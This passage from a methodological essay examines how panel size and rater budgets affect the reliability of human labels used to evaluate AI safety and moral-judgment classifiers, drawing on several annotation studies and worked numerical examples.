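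This is lower than the 29% and 32% that the fitted toxicity and offensiveness models gave for panels of three. Still, more than one verdict in five would change with new raters. The researchers selected tweets evenly across levels of agreement among several automatic classifiers, so hard cases are probably more common in this sample than on Twitter as a whole.

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten raters judge whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages contained a personal attack. They split each comment's raters at random into two groups and measured how well one group's votes predicted the other's. They settled on ten raters because adding more brought little further improvement.

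That finding concerns how well the votes rank comments from least to most likely to be an attack, as measured by a rank correlation and a similar score. Votes can rank comments well even when the verdicts on borderline comments are unstable. If nearly all harmless comments get no votes and nearly all obvious attacks get ten, a few hundred comments with about five votes will barely affect the ranking score.

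A flip rate for these data could also be misleading, because only 0.9% of comments in the random sample had a majority for "attack". If two panels each marked 0.9% of comments as attacks, their verdicts would differ on at most 1.8% of comments, even if no comment was marked by both. When the harmful label is this rare, the useful figure is the share of "attack" verdicts that a second panel would confirm.

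In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would vote, then let practitioners choose what kinds of people should sit on the jury for toxic comments. The practitioners chose diverse juries, which altered 14% of the classifications. The juries represented a different population and their votes were predictions, so the 14% is not a flip rate between random panels. Still, it suggests that changing who judges can alter about as many verdicts as some of the increases in panel size described above.

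### Moral verdicts

No published study seems to have drawn small panels from a large pool of moral or harm ratings and reported how often the majority verdict changed. Pandita and colleagues write that "very little data exists" on how repeatability improves as the pool of raters grows. They resampled DICES and two other datasets to compare AI models, but did not count changed verdicts.

Some existing moral datasets have enough judgements per item to form two separate panels of raters. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses 9,998 Reddit posts in which people describe something they did. Each post has at least 50 comments judging whether the poster was at fault, enough for two panels of 25. In Scruples, an earlier collection of such judgements, at least half of the anecdotes have eight or more, enough for two panels of three.

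Reddit commenters, however, are not independent raters. They choose which posts to judge, and they can read earlier comments before writing their own. The 2026 study avoided counting Reddit's up- and downvotes partly because these accumulate in favor of the majority verdict. The comments may have a milder form of the same problem. If early comments sway later ones, two panels drawn from the same thread will agree more often than two panels of people who judged the post separately. A low flip rate between the panels would then partly reflect the order in which people commented.

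Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested repeatability by bringing the same online juries back together for similar cases. They changed the members' pseudonyms so that they would not realise they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority. Combining the members' views without discussion made the decisions less consistent.

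This last result is possible because a closely divided panel can be less consistent than its members, even though averaging usually reduces noise. Suppose three people each have an 80% chance of repeating their earlier vote. If they first voted 3–0, the majority repeats its verdict 90% of the time. If they first voted 2–1, it does so only 70% of the time, because the verdict usually reverses if one person in the majority switches. Hu and colleagues used parallel cases and the same people, so their experiment does not measure what a new panel would decide.

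The missing measurement for harm would be easy to make because the ratings in both DICES sets are public. Aroyo and colleagues mention resampling them at more typical panel sizes as one intended use. For each conversation in the smaller set, one could repeatedly draw two separate panels of three raters and count how often their majorities differ. The result would apply to deliberately provocative conversations, half of which the researchers selected because they already carried an "unsafe" label.

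## More raters or more items on a fixed budget

Suppose a company can pay for 1,500 judgements and wants to know which of two classifiers is better at flagging harmful chatbot answers. A classifier here is any system that gives each item one of two labels. The company could buy one judgement on each of 1,500 answers, three on each of 500, or fifteen on each of 100. The number of items (N) times the number of raters per item (K) must equal the budget, so more raters per item means fewer items.

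However the budget is split between raters and items, both classifiers should judge the same answers. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out that items differ in difficulty, so testing two systems on different items confuses the systems' quality with the items' difficulty.

One rater per answer is often best for picking the better classifier, even though single judgements are very unreliable.

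### The case for one rater per item

Suppose the company wants the classifier that matches the population majority more often, and that 70% of the population supports the majority label on every answer. One classifier matches that label on 80% of answers and the other on 75%, and their errors are independent of each other and of the raters' votes. The table gives the approximate chance that the better classifier scores higher, with ties settled by a coin toss.

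| Raters per answer | Answers | Labels that match the population majority | Expected gap between the scores | Chance that the better classifier wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 70% | 2.0 points | 90% |
| 3 | 500 | 78% | 2.8 points | 86% |
| 5 | 300 | 84% | 3.4 points | 84% |
| 15 | 100 | 95% | 4.5 points | 78% |

As the panels grow, the labels get better but the comparison gets worse.

When the two classifiers disagree on an answer, a wrong label gives the point to the wrong one. If q is the chance that a label is right, this shrinks the true gap by a factor of 2q − 1, so with single raters the gap of 5 points looks like 2. Panels of three multiply the visible gap by the factor given earlier, 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Putting the same labels on three times as many answers leaves the visible gap alone but divides its random error by √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt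 use this comparison to explain their result. Since

√3 > 1 + 2q(1 − q)

for every q, extra answers help more than extra raters even when the extra raters help most.

Squaring the two sides shows roughly how much labels from panels of three are worth compared with the same number of labels on separate items. They are worth at most 1.5²/3, or 75%, as much. With 70% support they are worth 67%, so 1,500 labels from panels of three rank the classifiers about as well as 1,000 labels on separate items. With 90% support they are worth only 46%, because the second and third raters usually give the same label as the first.

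The inequality is not a full proof, because its bounds may be looser for one design than for the other. Dorner and Hardt base their proof on Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of an unlikely average shrinks as the sample grows. They show that under certain conditions, and with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. They conjecture that this also holds for small budgets, and found no exception in a numerical search of nearly five billion combinations of label accuracy, classifier accuracy and margin.

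The same mathematics gives the number of systems a benchmark can compare. With one label on each of 1,500 items, and each label right 75% of the time, Dorner and Hardt can guarantee a 95% chance of picking out a classifier that is ten points more accurate than each of 17 rivals.

The verdicts on individual items are still unstable. In the first row of the table, about 450 of the 1,500 labels contradict the population majority, and a new set of raters would change about 630. The better classifier still usually scores higher because wrong labels affect both classifiers' scores nearly equally. But a company that used these labels to decide which answers to block would be wrong on about three in ten.

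Some evidence from a different task, predicting how a panel will vote, also favors spreading labels across more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on three collections of emotion labels. A second additional label on the same item improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The study does not present this as a universal rule.

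### Conditions and exceptions

Dorner and Hardt assume that on every item a random rater is more likely to be right than wrong. This is true by definition if the population majority is the standard and the raters are a random sample of that population, except on items that split the population exactly in half. The assumption can fail if the raters come from another population or misread the instructions. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend collecting several labels per item on a small pilot set, fixing the instructions and the rater pool, and only then switching to single labels.

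They also assume that, where the classifiers disagree, labels are at least as accurate when the better classifier is right as when the worse one is. A classifier trained on part of the test set could break this assumption by learning the label errors. They further assume that support rates do not vary much more among the answers that only the worse classifier gets right. If they did, panels could have an advantage that the simple calculation misses.

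Even when these conditions hold, Dorner and Hardt make an exception for measuring how accurate a classifier is, rather than which of two is better. In the example, the classifiers match the population majority on 80% and 75% of answers. Single labels would give them scores of about 62% and 60%, while panels of fifteen would give about 77% and 72.5%.

The other exception is when items are expensive. A carefully written moral scenario can take an expert an hour, whereas chatbot answers may cost almost nothing. Adding the cost of items to the earlier calculation shows when panels are worth using. With 70% support on every item, panels of three become the better choice once a new item costs about as much as one rating. If an item costs as much as ten ratings, the best panel has nine to eleven raters. With 90% support, panels of three become the better choice only when an item costs more than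 four ratings. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against using panels for expert-written test sets.

### Scoring against one rater at a time

Dorner and Hardt use the population majority as the standard. On subjective questions, Resnick and colleagues would instead score a classifier against individual raters and average the results, which measures how many people agree with it. One randomly chosen rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of this average.

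Their simplest example is a set of items with 60% support for "yes" and a classifier that always says "yes". It agrees with 60% of people, so its average score against individual raters is 0.6. Its expected score is 0.65 against the majority of three raters and about 0.98 against the majority of 101, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows. Larger panels measure more precisely whether the classifier matches the majority view, but it still agrees with only 60% of people.

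Changing the question can reverse a ranking. In another of their examples, 35% of items have 90% support for "yes" and the other 65% have 30% support. One classifier always outputs "yes" and the other always outputs "no".

| Scored against | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three raters | 0.481 | 0.519 |
| Population majority | 0.35 | 0.65 |

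The classifier that always outputs "yes" agrees with slightly more people per item on average. The one that always outputs "no" matches the majority on far more items, but those majorities are smaller. Neither classifier is better for every use.

This example also breaks one of Dorner and Hardt's conditions. If the population majority is the standard, the classifier that labels everything "no" is better. But single labels are right only 70% of the time on the items it gets right, compared with 90% on the items the other classifier gets right. One rater per item therefore favours the wrong classifier, and adding items only makes the wrong result more certain. Panels of three would rank the two correctly. Something similar could happen when comparing a strict harm classifier with a lenient one, if nearly everyone objects to the harmful answers but a sizeable minority also objects to the harmless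 ones.

Resnick and colleagues recommend asking two questions before choosing a standard: whether each item has an objectively right answer, and whether a mistake on an obvious item is as bad as a mistake on a borderline one. A missed tumour, for example, harms the patient equally whether 60% or 90% of radiologists would have spotted it. If both answers are yes, they recommend scoring against confirmed answers, such as biopsy results, for which a majority vote is only a substitute.

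Agreement with raters' labels can be a poor substitute for accuracy. In one scenario from Resnick and colleagues, half the items are truly positive, and raters are wrong on 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones. A classifier that is right 99% of the time would agree with only 74% of single labels and 88% of the majority verdicts of five raters. Larger panels bring the score closer to the true accuracy, but they do not always rank classifiers more accurately. Resnick and colleagues also construct a case in which the right answer is whatever most people would say, and one classifier is right on 74% of items and another on 64%. One rater per item ranks the two correctly, but panels of three reverse the order. The expected gap between the classifiers' scores is under 0.2 percentage points with one rater or three, so a test of ordinary size would be unlikely to detect it in either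 case.

They consider such cases uncommon, because questions whose answers nobody can check are usually subjective. But an institution can also choose to follow the majority. If a platform promises to remove any post that most of its users would find harmful, the majority view among all its users is the right answer under that rule, so a majority label is a sensible target, although a small panel gives only a rough estimate of that view.

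Scoring raters separately does not by itself favour large panels. Let B and W again be the variances between and within items. If all ratings are independent draws, the variance of the overall average is

(B + W/K) / N = (K·B + W) / (N·K)

With the budget N·K fixed, this variance is lowest at K = 1. In the toxicity model, where B makes up 27% of the total variance, five raters per item would estimate the overall share of "harmful" ratings with about twice the variance of one rater on each of five times as many items. Someone who already has five ratings per item is still better off using them all, because discarding four would add noise.

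### When dozens of raters per item help

The case for larger panels comes mainly from simulations. Pandita and colleagues (2025) tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and panels from 1 to 500 raters per item. They compared the ideal and distorted models described earlier, here with 30% noise.

One of their measures was accuracy, the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human rating. Another was total variation, which compares each label's share of the model's answers with its share of the human ratings and adds up the differences. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the two models and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

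| Ratings | Possible labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

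For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. Pandita and colleagues explain that more raters raise the accuracy of both models, which narrows the gap between them, while fewer items make the scores noisier. In one set of simulations with 2,500 toxicity ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. Ties, which are common with few items, probably account for some of the drop.

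The exception is the dataset with twelve labels, where a single vote often misses the most common answer. In artificial data with one label more common than the rest, the best number of raters for accuracy rose from 1 with two labels to 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Dorner and Hardt leave tasks with more than two labels as an open problem, so this does not contradict their result.

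Total variation requires more raters per item because a single rating cannot show how opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of the population calls the fasting answer harmful, and a model does so in 60% of its replies. One of its replies matches a random rater 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always says "harmful" matches 60% of the time, so it scores higher on single ratings even though it never gives the minority view.

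The customary three to five raters per item may be a poor compromise, with too few items to test accuracy well and too few raters to show the spread of opinion well. In the toxicity simulations with 2,500 ratings, the better model scored better on total variation 86% of the time with one rater per item, about 77% with 5 to 25, and 87% with 250. With one rater and one model answer per item, total variation ranks models exactly as accuracy does.

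The small budgets for total variation may not be enough to test real models. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight items. Eight were enough in the simulation because the noise affected every item in the same random way. A real model might do badly only on medical questions, and a test with eight items could easily contain none. The best panel size also depends on the statistical question. For the three value-laden datasets, 5 to 7 raters per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for the difference in total variation, but 80 to 140 were best for detecting a difference.

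If a model can state a probability, single ratings can test how well it reflects divided opinion. One possible score is the squared difference between the model's stated probability of "harmful" and a rater's vote, counted as 1 or 0. On the fasting answer, a model that says 60% has an expected error of 0.24, and one that says 90% has an expected error of 0.33. The more faithful model has the lower error on average, even with only one rater per item. Resnick and colleagues' argument for single raters covers scores of this kind, whereas Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not handle models that output probabilities. The need for dozens of raters therefore comes partly from the choice of score.

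### Numerical ratings

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* reports similar simulations for numerical ratings, based on seven datasets. Its main score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean. With 1,000 items, separating the two models on this score took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total. Most test sets have far fewer.

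The total number of ratings needed depends heavily on how different the models are. For the offensive tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree*, detecting a small distortion took 20,000 ratings (100 per tweet), while detecting one twice as large took only 2,500 (50 per tweet).

Absolute error is sensitive to panel size because rater noise can hide a model's mistakes. Suppose ratings of an answer vary around the population average with a standard deviation of 2 points. One model predicts the average perfectly and another is always half a point too high. Against single ratings, the expected error is about 1.60 for the first model and 1.65 for the second, a difference of 0.05. Against the average of 25 ratings, the expected errors are about 0.32 and 0.54, a difference of 0.22.

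Using 25 raters per answer is not necessarily the best use of a fixed budget. If each model gives one fixed prediction per answer and the budget is 1,000 ratings, the expected difference is about 3.3 standard errors with one rater on each of 1,000 answers and 3.8 with 25 raters on each of 40, so the two designs are nearly equal. In the published simulations, however, each model also gives K noisy ratings per item. Raising K therefore makes both the human and the model averages more precise, which probably explains some of the benefit of large panels in those simulations.

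The study also counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average. It concludes that extra items improve this count more than extra raters do, because small changes in the averages often don't change which model is closer. But for the small distortion, even this count worked best with 100 raters per item on six of the seven datasets, so the advantage of extra items may depend on the data.

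### Matching the design to the goal

Most of the disagreement between these studies disappears once each result is tied to a goal and a score.

| Goal | Score | How to spend a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Find which classifier matches the population majority more often | Accuracy with two labels | One rater per item, if items are cheap and label errors do not favour the worse classifier |
| The same, with many possible labels | Accuracy | Possibly dozens of raters per item |
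| Find which classifier agrees with more people | Average agreement with individual raters | One rater per item, if items are cheap |
| Find which model states better probabilities | Squared error against individual votes | One rater per item, if items are cheap |
| Find which model's answers best mirror the spread of opinion | Total variation | Dozens of raters per item, but enough items to cover the subject |
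| Find which model better predicts average ratings | Mean absolute error | Often 25 or more raters per item, fewer if the models differ greatly |
| Get the right verdict on each item | Panel error | As many raters as that item needs |

Korn and Welty, summarising the 2025 simulations, compare the choice to judging a restaurant. Asking 1,000 people to try one meal each gives a good idea of the restaurant overall, while asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals gives more information about particular dishes. But if a dish divides people 55 to 45, even 20 diners would often get the majority opinion wrong.

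### Why later simulations favoured forty raters

The 2026 simulations by Pandita and colleagues, which resampled real ratings, complicate the advice on accuracy. When 30% of the distorted model's answers were replaced, accuracy worked best with 40 raters per conversation on DICES, 100 per item on the offensiveness data, and still just one per item on the toxicity data. The simulations do not distinguish between several possible explanations.

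One possible explanation is that the same people judged many items. When Pandita and colleagues kept each DICES rater's judgements together, K was the number of people in the whole study, so one rater per item meant that a single person judged every conversation. Dorner and Hardt instead assume a new, randomly chosen rater for every label. But 40 raters also worked best on DICES when the raters were drawn separately for each conversation, so shared raters cannot be the whole explanation.

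Another limitation is that K also sets the number of answers each model gives. The ideal model in these simulations is a sample of K human votes, and its verdict is the most common vote. On the fasting answer, such a model would match the population majority 60% of the time with one vote and about 90% with 41. A real classifier that gives one fixed verdict does not improve when its tester hires more raters. The 2025 simulations had the same limitation, so it does not explain why the two studies differ, but it makes both less informative about fixed-verdict classifiers.

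The studies also used different data. The 2025 simulations drew support rates from smooth curves fitted to each dataset, while the later ones used the actual votes. The toxicity comments had only five votes each, and large panels redrawn from so few votes understate disagreement. This may partly explain why the results for that dataset favored one rater per item.

The best panel size may not be well determined. Pandita and colleagues report the panel size K that gave the lowest p-value at the smallest budget that worked. For the F1 score, which also uses majority labels but balances missed cases against false alarms, the best K on DICES with raters drawn separately was 40 when 30% of answers were replaced and 1 when 20% were. A jump that large suggests that quite different panel sizes perform about equally well, or that the simulations are too noisy to rank them.

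The DICES result is therefore weak evidence against Dorner and Hardt's theorem but a good reason to count people as well as ratings. In educational and psychological testing, researchers plan for this with a D-study. They estimate how much variation comes from items, raters and other sources, then calculate how precise different designs would be. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the method to AI judges. A D-study divides the variance from each source by the number of units the design averages over, so only more raters can reduce the variance due to raters.

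In the earlier example with five raters, differences in strictness alone gave the overall share of "harmful" ratings a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, no matter how many answers the five judged. If 150 such raters each judge ten different answers, the standard deviation from those differences falls to about 0.8 points.

Comparing two classifiers on the same labels removes some of this variation, but not if one classifier is stricter than the other. Five unusually strict raters would then consistently favour the stricter classifier, and having them label more answers would not correct the result.

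## What a validation set with one to three raters per item can show

Most people who test an AI system against human labels use an existing validation set, often with one to three raters per item, and have to decide what a score such as 84% means. The system may depart from the majority view on 16% of the items, or it may always follow the majority view while 16% of the labels differ from it.

### How recent datasets arrive at their labels

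Three raters per item is a common choice for moral questions among the 2026 datasets described here, though these are not a representative sample. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an older set of moral test questions, with questions such as whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. In *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), people saw a picture and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable an action would be in that situation. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) used 100 everyday dilemmas with two options each.

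Panels vary more among safety datasets, which record whether a chatbot's reply or an AI agent's action is unsafe. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) used three safety experts, who judged each reply against a written description of the risk. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) had two people check 185 replies to harmful requests. *HarmThoughts* (2026) used groups of four raters to label sentences from AI models' written reasoning, and *AURA-Eval* (2026) used a pool of six to judge how AI agents handled risky tasks.

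| Study | Raters per item | Final label | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machidon and colleagues | 3, from a pool of 5 | Majority | 88% of pairs, kappa 0.76 |
| Park and colleagues | 3 | Average | Alpha 0.74 |
| Shafiei and colleagues, which option to choose | 3 | Majority | 65–69% of pairs, kappa 0.32–0.36 |
| *Beyond Binary Labels* | 3 | Majority | All three agreed on 98% |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 2 | Authors settled disagreements | Kappa 0.95 (refusal), 0.96 (unsafe) |
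| *HarmThoughts* | 4 | Majority | Kappa 0.74 and 0.80 in two groups |
| *AURA-Eval* | From a pool of 6 | Majority, then reviewers for unresolved items | 165 items unanimous, 67 with a majority, 11 tied |

(Kappa, like alpha, measures agreement corrected for chance.)

Some datasets have only about one to three labels for most items. In *DANGERLENS* (2026), which looks for dangerous content hidden inside AI models, one person rated all 700 items and a second person rated 100 of them. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), five people labelled 2,787 groups of tasks, apparently with one label per group, and four people each labelled a smaller set of 100. The Gab Hate Corpus, an older collection of social media posts, has about three ratings per post, according to counts in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021).

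Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question. When Shafiei and colleagues asked which option was better for the person described in the dilemma, kappa was 0.92. When they asked which option to choose, it was about a third. On that second question, 65% to 69% of rater pairs agreed, which with three raters and two options means that only about half the dilemmas got a unanimous verdict. Their main measure uses the first question to test whether a person's race or gender moved an AI model towards or away from the option that benefits that person. This avoids the unstable verdicts, but it cannot show whether the model made the right choice.

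*AgentBoundary* reports a similar contrast in an audit of AI agents' behaviour. Raters gave exactly the same score 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's actions, but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness.

A kappa from a study of moral verdicts may not measure moral agreement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.588 between two human raters, who gave the same answer on 67.8% of 59 items. The raters read advice written by AI models and decided which of five verdicts it expressed, so the kappa measures agreement about what a text means, not how often two people would blame the same person. Similarly, the raters in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) classified 229 acts by the kind of moral concern involved, where 92.1% of pairs agreed, and by its intensity, where 88.8% did.

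### The ceiling on measured agreement

Suppose 60% of the items in a validation set are clear, with 90% of the population supporting one label, and the other 40% are close, with 60% support, like the fasting answer. A perfect system here always gives the label that most of the population would give. A guessing system does the same on the clear items but picks between the two labels at random on the close ones.

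Against a single rater, the perfect system's expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 78%, and the guessing system's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. Larger panels give the following results.

| Labels from | Perfect system | Guessing system | Gap | Items needed to show the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 78% | 74% | 4 points | 980 |
| 3 raters | 84% | 78% | 6 points | 450 |
| 5 raters | 87% | 79% | 7 points | 290 |
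| Whole population | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 40 |

The last column gives the approximate number of items for an 80% chance of finding, with a p-value below 0.05, that the perfect system is better. It assumes that both systems judge the same items and that each item gets its own random raters. So many items are necessary because the two systems give different answers on only a fifth of them, and on those a panel of three sides with the better system just 65% of the time. With 100 items and three raters, the chance of a significant result is about one in four. With 500 items it is about 84%. (Counting ratings instead of items, one rater per item is still the cheapest design, as in the earlier comparisons of classifiers.)

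No system can score higher on average than the perfect system unless it has learned the habits of the particular people on the panel. A company that required 90% agreement with human labels would be asking for more than the perfect system would average with any panel of nine or fewer raters.

Agreement between people is a poor substitute for this ceiling. In the example, two random raters agree on 70% of items. The guessing system matches a random rater on 74%, so it could be advertised as agreeing with people better than they agree with each other, even though it guesses on every close item. Comparing a rater with a panel that includes that rater gives too high an estimate. Each member of a panel of three agrees with the panel's majority on 85% of items, slightly more than the perfect system does, because the member's own vote counts toward the majority.

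For a real dataset we don't know the mix of clear and close items, but the agreement between pairs of raters still limits where the ceiling can be. If a is the share of pairs that agree on a yes/no question, the perfect system's expected agreement with the majority of three lies between

a and ½ + ½(2 − a)√(2a − 1)

The lower limit applies if every item is either unanimous or almost evenly split, and the upper limit if all items are equally divisive. In the worked example, a is 0.70, so the limits are 70% and 91%, and the actual ceiling is 84%.

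For the ethics scenarios of Machidon and colleagues, where a is 0.881, the ceiling is between 88% and 99%. The three strongest models they tested (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, so they might already be at the ceiling or ten points below it. For choosing an option in the dilemmas of Shafiei and colleagues, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Collecting at least four ratings per item on a sample would narrow these ranges, because it would show how often votes split 2–2.

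Switching to chance-corrected figures doesn't necessarily help. Machidon and colleagues report kappas of 0.849 to 0.857 between these models and the human majority, and 0.755 among the humans, but raw agreement is nearly the same in both cases, at about 88%. The published numbers imply that the kappas correct for chance agreement of about 22% for the models and about 51% for the humans, so they are not comparable.

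The dependence on panel size also appears in real safety labels. Five AI models labeled each example in *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, and ten people then checked each example in a sample. On chatbot replies written to be borderline, the dataset's labels matched individual people's votes 72.6% of the time and the majority vote of the same ten people 82.7% of the time. Both calculations used the same labels and votes, so the ten-point difference comes only from combining the votes.

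Zhao and colleagues counted every 5–5 vote as a mismatch, which lowered the second figure. In the worked example, the same rule would lower the perfect system's score against ten raters from 89% to 85%. The remaining mismatches in *BabelSafe* probably include ties, panels that were unrepresentative by chance, and labels that most speakers of the language would reject, but the totals don't separate them.

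### Keeping only the unanimous items

A common remedy is to discard the items on which raters disagreed and keep the rest as a clean test set. In the worked example, this removes fewer close items than one might hope and also discards many clear ones.

With three raters, 73% of the clear items and 28% of the close items get a unanimous vote. Unanimous items therefore make up 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.28, or 55%, of all items, and about a fifth of them (0.112 out of 0.55) are close items. On 23% of these unanimous close items, all three raters chose the label that most of the population would reject.

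| Raters per item | Items kept | Close items among those kept | Close items discarded | Clear items discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 48% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 20% | 72% | 27% |
| 5 | 39% | 9% | 91% | 41% |

Larger panels produce a purer set of clear items, but a smaller one.

Filtering also raises every score, even though neither system has improved. Keeping only the items with three unanimous raters raises the perfect system's expected score from 84% to 95% and the guessing system's from 78% to 90%. A reader who sees only the 90% might think the guessing system is nearly as good as possible, when it guesses on two fifths of the original items.

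In this example the filter barely weakens the comparison between the two systems. Showing the difference would take about 470 labelled items before filtering, compared with 450 if no filter were used. The increase is small because the labels on the surviving close items are more accurate. The more serious loss is that the filter removes the fasting answer and most items like it, which are the cases where a developer has to decide whose values the system should follow.

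Real datasets show the same rise in scores. Park and colleagues tested whether AI models could rank actions in the same picture by acceptability, using pairs of actions whose average ratings differed by at least a point. The models ranked 53% to 62% of the pairs as people did, while one rater agreed with the average of the other two on the order of 71.8% of pairs. After they dropped the scenarios with the most disagreement, the human figure rose to 79.9% and the best model's to 66.4%.

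*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the combined judgement of several AI models with human ratings of 400 moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas that people rated as totally moral or totally immoral, the two matched 67.5% of the time when people judged by moral rules and 77.9% when they judged by overall benefit. On all 400, the figures were 56.3% and 60.8%. A benchmark with only the clear-cut dilemmas would therefore have shown agreement 11 to 17 percentage points higher for the same system.

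Whether it is reasonable to drop an item depends on why raters disagreed about it. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight of 251 sampled items. Four had unclear scenarios that no panel could have judged properly, so removing them fixed a flaw in the test. The other four had more than one defensible label, and removing them made the test easier.

Filtering can also suit a narrow purpose. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studies how context changes an AI model's willingness to break a moral rule, so it needs scenarios in which exactly one of two actions breaks the rule. It kept only the scenarios that all three annotators agreed met this condition. In at least 42 of the original scenarios, the annotators disagreed about one or both actions. The result applies to dilemmas with a clear rule violation, which are the study's intended subject.

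The filter is harder to justify when the aim is to test how far an automated judge can replace people. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, built a set for this purpose with two raters per answer, though it covers the general quality of answers, not values. They excluded answers whose two scores differed by more than a point. About 84% of answers remained, so the test leaves out the roughly one in six on which the raters disagreed most, which an automated judge in use would also have to score.

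*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* reports results for both the full set and the unanimous subset. Reporting both shows how a system performs where people agree and makes readers less likely to mistake the subset for the whole task.

### Which conclusions the labels support

A set with one to three raters per item can support a claim about average agreement with people like the raters. In the worked example, the perfect system's 84% would have a margin of error of about three points either way with 500 items, if each item had its own random panel. The claim does not extend to people in general. The five people who labelled the 500 ethics scenarios, for example, share a broadly Central European background. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the paper's authors checked an automated safety judge and on average reclassified 11.33% of its "unsafe" verdicts as safe. This shows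 that the judge is stricter than those three authors, but the paper concludes that it is stricter than humans.

Such a set can also reveal large differences between systems. In the utilitarian part of the ethics scenarios, where the task is to choose the option with the better overall consequences, the small open model Gemma 12B matched the human majority on 50.5% of about 100 items, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on 91.9%. This 41-point gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of raters. But the best and third-best models on the full set differ by 0.6 points, or about three items out of 500. These models disagree with each other on roughly 9% of items, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of 1.3 points between two equally good models.

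The picture-based test gives similarly good evidence that people were ahead of the models, because the human score of 71.8% is, if anything, too low a standard. It comes from comparing one noisy rater with the average of two others, and a system that always gave the population's ordering would probably score higher.

Averages can reveal systematic differences even when individual labels are unreliable. Machidon and colleagues also asked for reasons. In one item, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three raters and every model rejected the excuse, but two raters called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all such items, the most common reason was "irrelevant" among people (37.9%) and "morally wrong" among the strongest models (57%). A difference that large across many items is hard to explain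 by chance.

The study's item-by-item comparison of reasons is weaker evidence. When raters and models picked moral principles to explain a verdict about an excuse, the overlap between two people's choices was only 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little human agreement for a model to match. The overlap between a person's choices and a model's averaged 0.235, which the paper treats as its strongest divergence.

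The labels cannot show that a particular output is acceptable. In the worked example, the population majority disagrees with a single rater's label 22% of the time, with a 2–1 verdict 29% of the time, and with a 3–0 verdict 5% of the time. These figures apply only to this mix of items, and a user who sees only the majority label can't tell a 2–1 vote from a 3–0 vote. Even a reliable verdict would show only what most people think. Park and colleagues therefore describe disagreement with their dataset as a departure from the annotators' consensus, not as proof that a model is morally wrong.

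The labels also cannot show that a particular disagreement is the system's mistake. All of the perfect system's apparent errors are cases where the panel missed the majority view. The guessing system disagrees with a panel of three on about 22% of items, and in 40% of those cases the system matches the population's majority view. About a third of its real departures from that view go unnoticed because the panel made the same choice. A developer who retrained the system on every apparent error would teach it many minority verdicts. Retraining only on items where the panel was unanimous would help, but the panel would still have missed the majority view in about a quarter of those disagreements.

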